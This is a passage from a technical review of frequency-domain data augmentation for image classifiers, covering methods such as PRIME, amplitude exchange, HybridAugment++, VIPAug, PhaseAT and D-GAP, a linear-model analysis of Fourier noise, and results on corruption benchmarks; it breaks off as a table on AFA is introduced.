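These figures are averages, and a particular filter may amplify fine waves while barely changing coarse ones. But it can't isolate a single fine wave, because it changes neighbouring frequencies almost identically. On a 32-pixel image, the random factors that a 3 by 3 filter applies at 12 and 13 cycles along one axis have a correlation of 0.99. A Fourier attack puts all its energy into one frequency, and PRIME's filter never produces an image like that from an ordinary photograph.

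The colour mapping can come much closer, because it is nonlinear and can create frequencies that the image lacked. In a 224-pixel image of a sky whose brightness rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 across its width, the term with $n=100$ adds $\beta\sin(100\pi x)$, which completes 30 cycles. At the highest ImageNet strength, $\sigma=0.05$, a typical coefficient gives this ripple a peak of 13/255 and a norm of about 8, half the norm of the waves in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet heat map. PRIME uses 20 neighbouring values of $n$ together, so on an even gradient it adds a group of waves with between 30 and 36 cycles, each very like a Fourier basis wave. In textured areas, the same mapping shifts pixels of nearly equal brightness in different directions, which looks like noise. This probably explains why the colour mapping helped most against noise in the ablations of Modas and colleagues.

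The effect is much weaker in PRIME's CIFAR-10 settings, where $n$ is at most 10 and $\sigma$ at most 0.01. Each term would add at most three cycles to the same gradient, with a typical peak below 3/255. PRIME's exposure to high-frequency waves therefore depends on the dataset it was tuned for, so robustness to such waves on ImageNet would not be good evidence for robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Exchanging amplitudes

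A more radical change is to discard an image's amplitudes altogether. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, combine the phases of one training image $x_i$ with the amplitudes of another, $x_j$:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(|F_j|\,e^{i\angle F_i}\big)$$

The new image combines the phases of $x_i$ with the amplitudes of $x_j$ and keeps the label of $x_i$. Suppose a coefficient of $x_i$ is $3+4i$, which has amplitude 5. If $x_j$ has amplitude 10 at that frequency, the new coefficient is $6+8i$, a wave with its crests in the same places but twice the amplitude. In this paired version, called APR-P, $x_j$ comes from shuffling the current batch. A single-image version, APR-S, makes two differently augmented copies of one image and takes the phases from one and the amplitudes from the other. APR-S makes milder changes, and the two versions can be used together.

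The method assumes that phase carries the structure of an object and amplitude mostly its surface appearance. The evidence includes swaps like that of the bird and the snake, and a 1981 finding by Oppenheim and Lim, recounted in *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026), that randomising the phase destroys recognisable shapes. Chen and colleagues explain the role of phase by treating each Fourier coefficient as a pair of contrasts between the parts of the image under a wave's crests and those under its troughs. The phase depends on the signs and relative sizes of these contrasts, so it records where the light and dark regions lie.

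It is less certain whether networks neglect phase. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an image combines the phase of a revolver with the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle. People recognise it as a revolver, but a convolutional network labels it a jigsaw puzzle. Chen and colleagues give similar examples from CIFAR-10, but selected images do not show how often networks follow the amplitude. Together with the results of Yıldırım and of Ricci and colleagues, these examples suggest that networks can use amplitude as a cue and sometimes prefer it. Amplitude exchange makes this cue unreliable, because a frog image may then have the amplitudes of a truck image.

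Exchanging amplitudes is also a kind of spectral filtering. It multiplies each frequency by $|F_j|/|F_i|$, which can differ sharply between neighbouring frequencies, unlike the factors of a small random filter. A smooth picture can gain a lot of fine detail from a picture of gravel. But the new amplitudes always come from a training image, so a strong, isolated wave at 12 cycles remains very unlikely.

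Several related methods alter the amplitudes in an image's Fourier spectrum. Many aim at domain generalisation, which means performing well on images from sources absent from training, such as another hospital's scanner. Xu and colleagues, as described in the review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), interpolate randomly between two images' amplitudes and train on both the original and the altered images. *SemAlign* (2026) stores amplitudes from earlier training images and swaps them in at random, and *CoDG-Net* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create new ones. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) combines amplitude exchange with adversarial perturbation.

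*SemAlign* also trains on images in which it sets every Fourier amplitude to the same constant and leaves the phases unchanged. On CIFAR-10's average spectrum, this would strengthen a 12-cycle wave about elevenfold relative to a two-cycle wave. It therefore gives fine detail far more weight than swapping amplitudes between natural images does.

### HybridAugment++

Neither PRIME nor amplitude exchange tells the network directly which frequencies to rely on. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, try to reduce reliance on high frequencies by making them misleading. Their basic method, HybridAugment, splits an image into a blurred part $\mathrm{LF}(x)$ and the remaining detail $\mathrm{HF}(x)=x-\mathrm{LF}(x)$, then joins parts from two images:

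$$\mathrm{HA}(x_i,x_j)=\mathrm{LF}(x_i)+\mathrm{HF}(x_j)$$

The combined image takes the label of $x_i$, the blurred image. A network that classified by the fine detail would often be wrong, because the detail comes from an unrelated picture. When Yucel and colleagues instead used the label of the image that supplied the detail, performance fell sharply.

HybridAugment++ also replaces the amplitudes of the blurred part with those of a third image $x_z$ before adding the detail:

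$$\mathrm{HA}^{++}(x_i,x_j,x_z)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(|F_{x_z}|\,e^{i\angle F_{\mathrm{LF}(x_i)}}\big)+\mathrm{HF}(x_j)$$

Yucel and colleagues tried exchanging amplitudes before splitting the image, but this worked poorly. Single-image versions use differently augmented copies of one image instead of separate images. Training applies the paired versions with probability 0.6 and the single-image versions with probability 0.5, and computes the loss on both the original and the altered images.

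The blur separates low and high frequencies only gradually. In tests on the CIFAR datasets with the blur's standard deviation fixed at 0.5 pixels, a 3 by 3 blur gave the best balance between clean and corruption performance. This blur keeps 98% of the amplitude of a wave with two cycles along one axis of a 32-pixel image, and 64% at 12 cycles. In the basic method, the mixed image's 12-cycle coefficient is therefore $0.64F_i+0.36F_j$. The correctly labelled image still supplies most of the fine detail, so high frequencies become less reliable but remain useful. A wider blur would discourage their use more strongly, but Yucel and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell as the blur grew, which fits the evidence that fine detail is informative.

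### Altering phase as well

Lee, Lee and Myung (2023) argue in *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation* that holding phase fixed leaves a network unprepared for corruptions that change phase. They compared the phases of an ImageNet image with those of its corrupted versions, averaged over all corruption types at medium severity, and found that most phases had changed.

Their objection applies to Fourier attacks too. In the CIFAR-10 example above, the added 12-cycle wave is 11 times as strong as the image's own component at that frequency. The resulting phase is therefore within about five degrees of the added wave's phase, whatever the image's original phase was. Exchanging amplitudes cannot produce this change because it leaves the phase unaltered.

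Lee and colleagues' method, VIPAug, exchanges amplitudes and also alters phases. It divides the spectrum into blocks of two by two frequencies, treats the strongest frequency in each block as "vital", and alters the phases of the others more. It adds a small random shift to every phase, with a standard deviation on CIFAR-10 of 0.001 for vital phases and 0.014 for the others, both less than one degree. At random, it also makes a far greater change, replacing most non-vital phases with those of fractal images. The objection may be sound, but correcting for it brought little improvement on CIFAR-10-C, where VIPAug had an error of 8.4%, compared with 8.7% for amplitude exchange alone.

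Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseAT*, go further and change only the phase. Their method shifts each phase by an amount $\delta$ of at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves every amplitude alone:

$$F'=|F|\,e^{i(\angle F+\delta)},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The method chooses the shifts by adversarial training, using five gradient steps that raise the loss and move the most influential frequencies furthest. It changes only the image's luminance, or brightness, so it causes few colour artefacts. The network then trains equally on clean and altered images.

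Sharshar and colleagues trained networks on tissue images from one hospital and tested them on images from four others. When they trained on images from one particular hospital, PhaseAT, which alters phase, raised average accuracy from 52.1% with ordinary training to 74.3%. A competing method that varies amplitude reached 72.1%. Because the two gains are so similar, it is hard to attribute either to a correct theory of what amplitude and phase mean. Much of both gains may come from training on more varied images.

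Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested more directly whether changing the frequencies a network uses makes it robust. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept the phases in one frequency band and scrambled the rest. They confirmed that reliance had moved towards the intact band by examining the spectrum of successful adversarial perturbations, which shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to.

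Changing which frequencies the networks relied on did little to improve their robustness to adversarial attacks. Networks steered towards low frequencies were about as robust as normally trained ones or slightly more so, while those steered towards 28 to 56 cycles per image, a band that matters to human recognition, became less robust. Ordinary filtering of the training images shifted the networks' reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness. The attacks were optimised separately for each image, so the result may not hold for perturbations made of a single wave. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that training a network to rely less on high frequencies makes it robust.

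### D-GAP

Most of these methods choose their changes without looking at the network. D-GAP, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *D-GAP*, measures which amplitudes the network depends on and changes those most. It starts from a labelled source image $x_1$ and an unlabelled image $x_2$ from the setting where the network will be used. For each frequency in a chosen square region of the spectrum, it computes how steeply the loss responds to the source image's amplitude:

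$$G(k,l)=\left|\frac{\partial L(f(x_1),y)}{\partial |F_1(k,l)|}\right|$$

D-GAP standardises these sensitivities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, passes them through a sigmoid function and clips the result to a set range. This gives a mixing weight $D(k,l)$ between 0 and 1, and the new amplitude is

$$|F_{\text{mix}}|=(1-D)\,|F_1|+D\,|F_2|$$

Suppose the source image has amplitude 10 and the target image 20 at two frequencies. The first frequency is one standard deviation more sensitive than average, so its weight is 0.73 and its new amplitude is 17.3. The second is one standard deviation less sensitive, which gives a weight of 0.27 and a new amplitude of 12.7. D-GAP combines the mixed amplitudes with the source image's phases. It then blends the result with an ordinary pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images, because amplitude mixing can blur the picture or introduce artefacts.

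Of the methods here, D-GAP targets frequency bias most directly, with a similar aim to augmentations against frequency shortcuts. However, it measures sensitivity at the image's existing amplitudes, which may differ from sensitivity to a strong wave that replaces them. It also needs images from the intended setting, which makes it less suited to unforeseen damage. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.3 points on four real-world datasets, ranging from 2.1 for wildlife photographs to 9.3 for galaxies. These datasets involve new locations and instruments, so the gains are only indirect evidence about robustness to added waves.

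The table compares the main designs, including the added waves of AugSVF and AFA.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves untouched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added waves (AugSVF, AFA) | Amplitude and phase at a few frequencies, whatever the image contains | Most other frequencies, apart from the effects of clipping and mixing | Extra copies of each image; AFA also needs a second normalisation branch in networks with batch normalisation |
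| PRIME | Amplitude, phase, position and colour | Black and full brightness under the colour mapping; image borders under the warp | 1.27 times standard training time on 100 ImageNet classes |
| Amplitude-Phase Recombination | Amplitude at every frequency | Phase | Fourier transforms of each image |
| HybridAugment++ | Fine detail, and amplitude in the blurred part | Phase in the blurred part | Very little to make the images, but the loss covers two batches |
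| VIPAug | Amplitude, and phase mainly where the image is weak | Phase at the strongest frequencies, almost exactly | Fourier transforms and a collection of fractal images |
| PhaseAT | Phase of the luminance channel | Amplitude and colour channels | Five gradient steps for each batch |
| D-GAP | Sensitive amplitudes most, plus pixel values | Phase, until the pixel blending | An extra gradient calculation and unlabelled images from the intended setting |

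## What Fourier noise does to a linear convolutional model

A convolutional network without nonlinear steps computes a weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers it has. It makes a poor image classifier, but one can work out exactly how added waves change it. The layers still matter because they affect which weighted sum gradient descent finds, creating a preference for sums that use few frequencies. Training on waves can remove this preference with squared loss, but with the losses that classifiers normally use, the preference stays and the waves only change the solutions it leads to.

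Let $\beta$ be the grid of weights, so that the network's output for an image $x$ is $\beta\cdot x=\sum_m\beta_m x_m$ and the sign of the output gives the class. Let $w_k$ be the Fourier coefficient of $\beta$ at frequency $k$, divided by $N$ so that the squared coefficients add up to the squared weights. Here $k$ stands for a pair of whole numbers, one for each axis. A wave of norm $s$ and phase $\varphi$ has a peak of $s\sqrt2/N$, and adding it to the image changes the output by

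$$\sqrt2\,s\,|w_k|\cos(\varphi-\theta_k)$$

where $\theta_k$ is the phase of $w_k$. The effect depends only on the network's coefficient at that one frequency. It reaches its maximum, $\sqrt2\,s|w_k|$, when the crests line up.

### When single waves do the most harm

A convolution with wrap-around edges multiplies each wave by a gain that depends on its frequency, and stacking layers multiplies these gains together. In a single-channel model with three layers, a frequency with a gain of 2 in each layer comes out eight times as strong, while one with a gain of 1 is unchanged. The input that the stack amplifies most is therefore a single wave.

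Tsuzuku and Sato's proof allows for many channels. The worst input has the same frequency in every channel, but its strength and phase may differ between channels. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, do not change this result, and batch normalisation does not either, because at test time it is only a fixed rescaling. Layers that move their filter several pixels at a time do change it, because they make certain frequencies indistinguishable. On a 32-pixel grid, a step of two pixels mixes waves of 3 and 13 cycles along an axis. This happens along both axes, so the worst input may combine up to four waves.

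These propositions are about the features inside the network. A final layer then reduces the features to one output, and the most harmful perturbation of a given norm is proportional to $\beta$, which may contain many frequencies. If $\beta$ is spread evenly over $m$ waves, the most harmful single wave changes the output by only $1/\sqrt m$ as much as the worst perturbation of equal norm, or a tenth as much for 100 waves. A Fourier attack on a linear classifier is therefore efficient only if training has concentrated $\beta$ on a few frequencies.

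### Why gradient descent favours few frequencies

Gunasekar and colleagues showed that it tends to do so. They studied networks with $L-1$ convolutional layers, whose filters are as wide as the image, followed by one fully connected layer. The data have two classes, $y=\pm1$, that some linear classifier separates perfectly. Under the exponential loss, gradient descent can always lower the loss further by scaling the weights up, so the weights never settle, but their direction can. If the loss goes to zero and the relevant directions and phases converge, the final direction is a stationary point of

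$$\min_\beta\Big(\sum_k|w_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n\ge1\ \text{for every training image}$$

The exponent comes from the number of layers. Gradient descent favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights across all layers. At each frequency, $w_k$ is the product of the $L$ layers' coefficients. For a product of a given size, the sum of squares is smallest when every factor has the same magnitude, $|w_k|^{1/L}$, which makes the sum $L|w_k|^{2/L}$.

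With three layers, one coefficient of size 1 has a penalty of 3. Eight coefficients of size 1/8 have the same total size but a penalty of 6, so the penalty favours using one frequency when one is enough. With two layers, the penalty is 2 in both cases, so the choice depends on the data. A fully connected linear network of any depth instead minimises the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm, which is 0.35 for the eight small coefficients and 1 for the single large one.

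Faghri and colleagues connected this preference to robustness through a known result on linear classifiers. Among those that separate the training data, the classifier with the smallest norm withstands the largest perturbations, as measured in the dual norm. For two layers, the norm is the sum of the $|w_k|$, and its dual is the largest Fourier coefficient of the perturbation. Gradient descent on a two-layer network therefore finds the linear classifier most robust to perturbations that may change every frequency at once, but each only by a small amount.

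A Fourier attack instead puts all its energy into one frequency. The best protection against it is to make the largest $|w_k|$ as small as possible, which means spreading the weights over many frequencies. So gradient descent does make the two-layer network maximally robust, but to a different kind of perturbation.

### Squared loss: the waves act as a penalty

Suppose that training adds to each image a wave $\delta$ of norm $s$, choosing frequency $k$ with probability $p_k$ and the phase uniformly. The average squared loss is

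$$\mathbb{E}\big(\beta\cdot(x+\delta)-y\big)^2=(\beta\cdot x-y)^2+2(\beta\cdot x-y)\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\cdot\delta]+\mathbb{E}[(\beta\cdot\delta)^2]$$

The middle term is zero, because a cosine averages to zero over all phases. In the last term the squared cosine averages 1/2, which cancels the factor of 2 from $(\sqrt2)^2$. What remains is

$$(\beta\cdot x-y)^2+s^2\sum_k p_k|w_k|^2$$

The sum runs over all $N^2$ cells of the Fourier grid. Most waves occupy two mirror-image cells, which share the wave's probability equally.

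The formula is exact for waves of any strength, as long as no pixel is clipped. If the strength varies, $s^2$ becomes the average squared norm. For an exponential distribution with mean 10, as in AFA's example settings, this average is 200, equivalent to a fixed norm of about 14. Three equally spaced phases, such as those in AugSVF, give exactly the same averages as a uniformly distributed phase, so adding a fourth phase doesn't change what a linear model learns under this loss.

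Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that noise acts as a penalty when it is independent from one input to the next. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, extended this result to a wide range of augmentations for linear models. In their analysis, the penalty depends only on the covariance of the change that the augmentation makes, so correlated Gaussian noise with the same covariance has the same effect. The regular stripes of Fourier noise therefore make no difference under squared loss. If every cell is equally likely, $p_k=1/N^2$ and the penalty is $s^2/N^2$ times the sum of the squared weights, the same as for white Gaussian noise of variance $s^2/N^2$ per pixel. Fourier noise has a different effect from white noise here only when the frequencies are sampled unevenly.

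Even uniform sampling affects some frequencies more than others. Suppose for simplicity that the coefficients of the training images at different frequencies are uncorrelated, and let $S_k$ be their average squared size. The best predictor with noise is then the best predictor without noise, with each coefficient multiplied by

$$\frac{S_k}{S_k+s^2p_k}$$

If $S_k$ is scaled to 1 at two cycles, CIFAR-10's average spectrum gives $S_k=1/126$ at 12 cycles. Waves of norm 3.2, drawn uniformly on a 32 by 32 grid, make $s^2p_k$ equal to 0.01 at both frequencies. The predictor then keeps 99% of its coefficient at two cycles but only 44% at 12. Although every wave is equally likely to be drawn, the waves discourage the use of fine detail because the images have so little energy there.

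Random filtering, as in PRIME, by contrast changes each of the image's waves by the same fraction on average, so its penalty in this model is proportional to $S_k$. This penalty multiplies every coefficient of the predictor by the same factor, which leaves the sign of every output unchanged. Any benefit PRIME's filters have for real classifiers therefore doesn't come from shifting a linear model from one frequency to another.

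Without noise, the architecture's implicit bias influences which of the many exact fits training finds. With noise, if every $p_k$ is above zero, the loss has exactly one minimum, so a convolutional and a fully connected network that both reach it compute the same function. This holds even for faint noise. Lin and colleagues show that as augmentation becomes vanishingly weak, the solution tends to the exact fit that minimises the penalty, which here is $\sum_k p_k|w_k|^2$. With uniform sampling, this is the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm, which does not favour solutions that use few frequencies.

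### Separable classes: the waves tighten the constraints

Bishop also analysed cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, under weak noise. For a logistic output with predicted probability $q$, his penalty is proportional to $q(1-q)$ times the squared slope of the logit. The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. But large classifiers can fit every training image, and when the data are separable, the weights keep growing. This increases the effect of the noise on the logit until the noise is too strong for Bishop's approximation.

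The result of Gunasekar and colleagues provides another way in. Each image with an added wave is simply one more training image, which the classifier must also get right. With enough copies to cover all frequencies and phases, the strictest requirement for each original image is

$$y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n-\sqrt2\,s\max_k|w_k|\ \ge\ 1$$

Fourier noise does not change the norm that gradient descent minimises, because the model's layers determine that norm. The noise penalises reliance on one large coefficient, but the model is still biased towards using few frequencies.

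A small example shows how the two interact. It is only an illustration. Suppose that every image of one class is the sum of the same four waves, each of norm 1, and that every image of the other class is the negative of that sum. Let $a_k=\sqrt2|w_k|$ be the model's largest response to a wave of norm 1 at frequency $k$. If the signs and phases match the images, the score is $a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4$, so all four frequencies are equally informative. Training with waves of norm 0.5 requires

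$$(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4)-0.5\max_k a_k\ge1$$

If the model uses $m$ frequencies equally, each response must be at least $1/(m-0.5)$, so the minimum norm is $m^{L/2}/(m-0.5)$. Without the waves it would be $m^{L/2}/m$. Unequal responses never give a lower minimum.

| Frequencies used | Response at each, with waves | Two layers: norm without / with waves | Three layers: norm without / with waves |
|---|---|---|---|
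| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 / 2.00 | 1.00 / 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.33 | 1.41 / 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.00 / 1.20 | 1.73 / 2.08 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.14 | 2.00 / 2.29 |

With two layers, the four options tie without the waves, and even very weak waves would make using all four frequencies optimal. With three layers, the training waves move the optimum only from one frequency to two, though stronger waves would move it further. One frequency is optimal below a norm of about 0.45, two up to 0.81, three up to 1.15, and all four above that. With four layers, all four would be optimal only above a norm of 1.71.

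These differences affect robustness to stronger waves. A model that relies equally on $m$ of the frequencies withstands any single wave of norm below $m$. All four options therefore pass the training test at norm 0.5, but the two-frequency model fails at norm 2 and the four-frequency model at norm 4.

In the same example, if training adds waves only at the first two frequencies, the model can avoid the extra penalty entirely by relying on the third alone, with a norm of 1. It would then classify every training image correctly but still fail on a wave of norm 1 at the third frequency. In this setting, the added waves shift the model's reliance to frequencies where training adds none.

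### Waves and white noise are no longer equivalent

Uniformly sampled waves and white noise have the same effect under squared loss but not under the margin constraints, which depend on the worst noisy copy rather than the average one. Consider a model that relies on a single frequency of a 32 by 32 image. White noise of norm $s$ typically has a component of about $s/32$ along the model's weights. A random wave matches the model's frequency only about once in 512 draws, but its component can then be as large as $s$. The mean squared component is $s^2/1024$ in both cases, while the extremes differ by a large factor.

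Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, proved how inefficient random noise is in this respect. They asked what margin, or distance between the training images and the decision boundary, augmentation guarantees for every linear classifier that fits the augmented data. If $n$ copies in $d$ dimensions carry random noise of norm $r$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the guaranteed margin is at most

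$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n+2\ln(1/\eta)}{d}}$$

For a million copies of 32 by 32 greyscale images and $\eta=0.01$, this is 19% of $r$. The number of copies needed to come close to $r$ grows exponentially with the dimension.

Waves need far fewer copies to constrain each frequency. If each wave is added at three equally spaced phases, one of them is always within 60 degrees of the model's own phase and has at least half the full effect. Covering all 513 non-constant waves this way takes about 1,500 copies per image. This advantage of Fourier noise applies only against single waves, and the same copies guarantee much less against perturbations that combine many frequencies to match $\beta$.

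Stronger noise can enforce a larger margin with fewer copies, but Rajput and colleagues also show that overly strong noise makes the classes inseparable. In the four-frequency example, this happens at norm 4. AFA's exponential distribution has no upper limit on strength, so with enough draws, any linear classifier would misclassify some copies. The constraint analysis therefore fits AugSVF's bounded waves better. With AFA, some errors on the augmented images are unavoidable, and how they are balanced against the clean images also matters.

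### What does not carry over to real classifiers

Even for linear networks, the theory is incomplete beyond two layers. Gunasekar and colleagues prove convergence only to a stationary point, which need not have the smallest norm. In the three-layer example with waves, each of the 15 ways to choose one to four frequencies with equal responses is a strict local minimum of the norm under the constraint. The table gives the solution with the smallest norm, but a network that starts out relying on one frequency may continue to do so.

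Early training may determine which solution the network reaches. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) restates an equation by Pinson and colleagues for how a convolutional filter learns. The filter's energy at a frequency grows in proportion to the energy it already has there, the strength of that frequency in the main patterns that distinguish the class averages, and how much of those patterns the network has yet to learn. The filter's energy therefore grows faster at first at frequencies that are strong in the dataset, which in natural images are usually the low ones. Waves with random phases average to zero and leave the class averages unchanged, so they should barely affect this first stage. Their penalty starts to matter later, once the network's coefficients have grown.

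Training also stops long before the limit that the theorems describe. On synthetic data, Faghri and colleagues found that a two-layer linear convolutional network approached the maximally robust classifier slowly and was still slightly short of it when training ended. Minimising the Fourier norm directly did reach that classifier.

Small filters change the preferred norm itself. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked this out for two-layer linear networks with one-dimensional inputs of length $D$. With filters as wide as the input, they recover the sum of the $|w_k|$. With filters one pixel wide, the norm is the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm, and the preference for few frequencies disappears. With filters two pixels wide and one input channel, the quantity that training minimises is

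$$2\sqrt D\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\frac{|w_k|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi k/D)}}$$

The penalty is low for low frequencies when $\alpha$ is near 1 and for high frequencies when $\alpha$ is near $-1$, so it favours predictors that keep to one end of the spectrum. The effect is small. For the same $\ell_2$ norm, the penalty is 29% lower for a predictor at either extreme than for one spread evenly over all frequencies. By comparison, with full-width filters and $D=32$, the penalty is 82% lower for a predictor that uses a single coefficient than for the evenly spread one.

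This formula treats low and high frequencies alike, so it does not explain why practical networks should favour high ones. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that stacking small filters creates this preference, and they tested the idea by hiding a class-specific signal in one band of the CIFAR-10 spectrum. All their linear networks could use a low-frequency signal almost perfectly. With a high-frequency signal, a network with three small-filter layers reached 98% accuracy, compared with 41% for its full-width counterpart. With only one convolutional layer, the gap was much smaller, at 54% against 41%. The small-filter networks were no sparser in frequency than the full-width ones, and were sometimes less sparse. The linear theory therefore probably explains why frequencies matter to real classifiers better than it predicts how few or which frequencies they will use.

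Nonlinear networks are the largest gap. Gunasekar and colleagues expect the bias they found to carry over to them only in a related form, and they note that even linear networks behave differently with several outputs, which any classifier with more than two classes normally has. Recent theory has made progress on models much simpler than a deep image classifier. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) works out the bias for networks of one or two neurons with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, trained with squared loss on very high-dimensional data. Unlike in a linear model, the solution depends on a subset of the training examples, and the data determine which ones.

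The penalty view extends to nonlinear networks only when the noise is weak. Bishop showed that training with small random noise makes such a network's output less steep around the training images. The same expansion applies to waves, with the slope along each wave replacing $w_k$. AugSVF's diluted waves may be weak enough, but waves of norm 10 on CIFAR-10 images are certainly too strong.

A linear model can withstand a wave at a given frequency only by keeping its coefficient there small compared with its margin. When the wave is strong, a nonlinear network could instead learn to detect the regular stripe pattern and discount it, while still relying on the same frequency in clean images. Low error under a Fourier attack is therefore weaker evidence of a change in frequency use for a deep network than for a linear model.

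## Results on common corruption benchmarks

Frequency augmentation raises accuracy on common corruptions in most published tests, sometimes by more than ten points. The gain may come from a change in which frequencies the network relies on, but it may also arise because the training images resemble the test corruptions, or because the network had more training than the one it is compared with.

### AugSVF on small images

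Soklaski and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with broad layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept AugMix's mixing procedure but varied the image edits it combines, and averaged the results of four training runs for each set of edits. They measured error rate and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time is off by ten points, and the RMS calibration error is the root mean square of such gaps. Both errors are given as percentages, and lower is better.

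| Edits in the mix | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C calibration error | CIFAR-100-C error | CIFAR-100-C calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.6 | 53.6 | 33.7 |
| Waves | 18.1 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
| Spatial | 15.2 | 12.2 | 42.0 | 21.3 |
| Spatial and waves | 11.6 | 9.8 | 38.6 | 18.0 |
| Spatial and tonal (AugMix) | 10.9 | 7.6 | 36.3 | 13.8 |
| AugMix plus four benchmark-like edits | 10.9 | 8.4 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
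| AugMix plus waves (AugSVF) | 9.9 | 6.7 | 34.8 | 12.1 |

Adding Fourier-basis waves reduces error in every pairing, but by less when more augmentations are already in use. On CIFAR-10-C, waves remove 8.9 points of error on their own, 3.6 when added to the spatial augmentations, and 1.0 when added to full AugMix. The other augmentations evidently supply much of the same robustness. Rotations and shears alone do better than waves alone, even though they add no noise, so a large part of the gain on this benchmark does not require training on noise at any particular frequency.

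The last percentage point of improvement is still probably due to the Fourier waves. Soklaski and colleagues also added changes in brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness, which overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. The error on CIFAR-10-C stayed at 10.9% and calibration got worse, so adding more augmentations is not enough, even when they resemble the test corruptions.

AugSVF's advantage over AugMix grows with the severity of the corruption. At the highest severity of CIFAR-100-C, it exceeds ten points for several kinds of noise and digital corruptions, but AugSVF does worse than AugMix on contrast changes and impulse noise. On clean images, AugSVF's error is slightly higher than AugMix's, at 5.2% against 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and 24.9% against 24.2% on CIFAR-100.

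### PRIME and its three operations

Modas and colleagues report that PRIME raises the ImageNet-C accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 38.1% to 55.0%. Elsewhere the paper gives the standard model's accuracy as 39.2%, which is close to the average of its scores on the 15 separate corruptions, so the gain is more likely 15.8 points than 16.9. AugMix reached 48.3%, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through networks with altered weights, reached 52.6%. PRIME and DeepAugment together reached 59.9%. On clean images, PRIME's accuracy was 77.0%, slightly above the standard model's 76.1%.

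PRIME's lead over AugMix is narrower on small images. With a ResNet-18, PRIME scored 89.8% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 88.6% for AugMix and 74.0% for standard training. On CIFAR-100-C, PRIME scored 68.2%, compared with 64.9% for AugMix and 51.9% for standard training.

On ImageNet-C, PRIME raised accuracy on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise by 33 to 37 points each, although it never adds noise to an image. These three of the 15 corruptions account for more than 40% of the average gain. Accuracy under brightness changes was already high at 68% and rose by less than four points.

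To find the source of the gains, Modas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 100-class subset of ImageNet with each operation alone and in combination, without the Jensen-Shannon loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Operations | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
| Filter | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
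| Warp | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Colour | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Filter and warp | 64.5 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Filter and colour | 67.5 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
| Warp and colour | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

The random filter alone achieves 14.4 of the 19.1 points. It is also the only operation that helps much with weather corruptions; colour mapping helps with noise but not with weather. Random filtering could not shift the linear model from one frequency to another, so its large effect here must depend on something absent from that model.

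One possible explanation is the network's internal statistics. Modas and colleagues took the same standard ResNet-18 and, without retraining it, recomputed its batch normalisation means and standard deviations from 400 unlabelled corrupted images. Its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, almost exactly what training with the filter achieves. The method needs examples of the corruption in advance, so it is not a competing defence. But the result means that much of the standard network's error comes from activations that have drifted out of their usual range, while the learned filters remain usable. An augmentation could reduce that part of the error by exposing the network to a wider range of activations, without changing the frequencies it uses.

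PRIME also doesn't need new altered images at every training step. With one altered copy of each training image, made before training began, the ResNet-18 reached about 65% accuracy on corrupted images. Four stored copies gave 67.2%, compared with 68.8% for fresh copies at every step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with four stored copies was within half a point of accuracy with fresh ones.

### AFA, and two scores for PRIME

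Vaish and colleagues tested AFA on three sets of corrupted ImageNet images: ImageNet-C; ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C; and ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take account of the scene's three-dimensional layout. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with AFA. CCT is a compact transformer with some convolutional layers.

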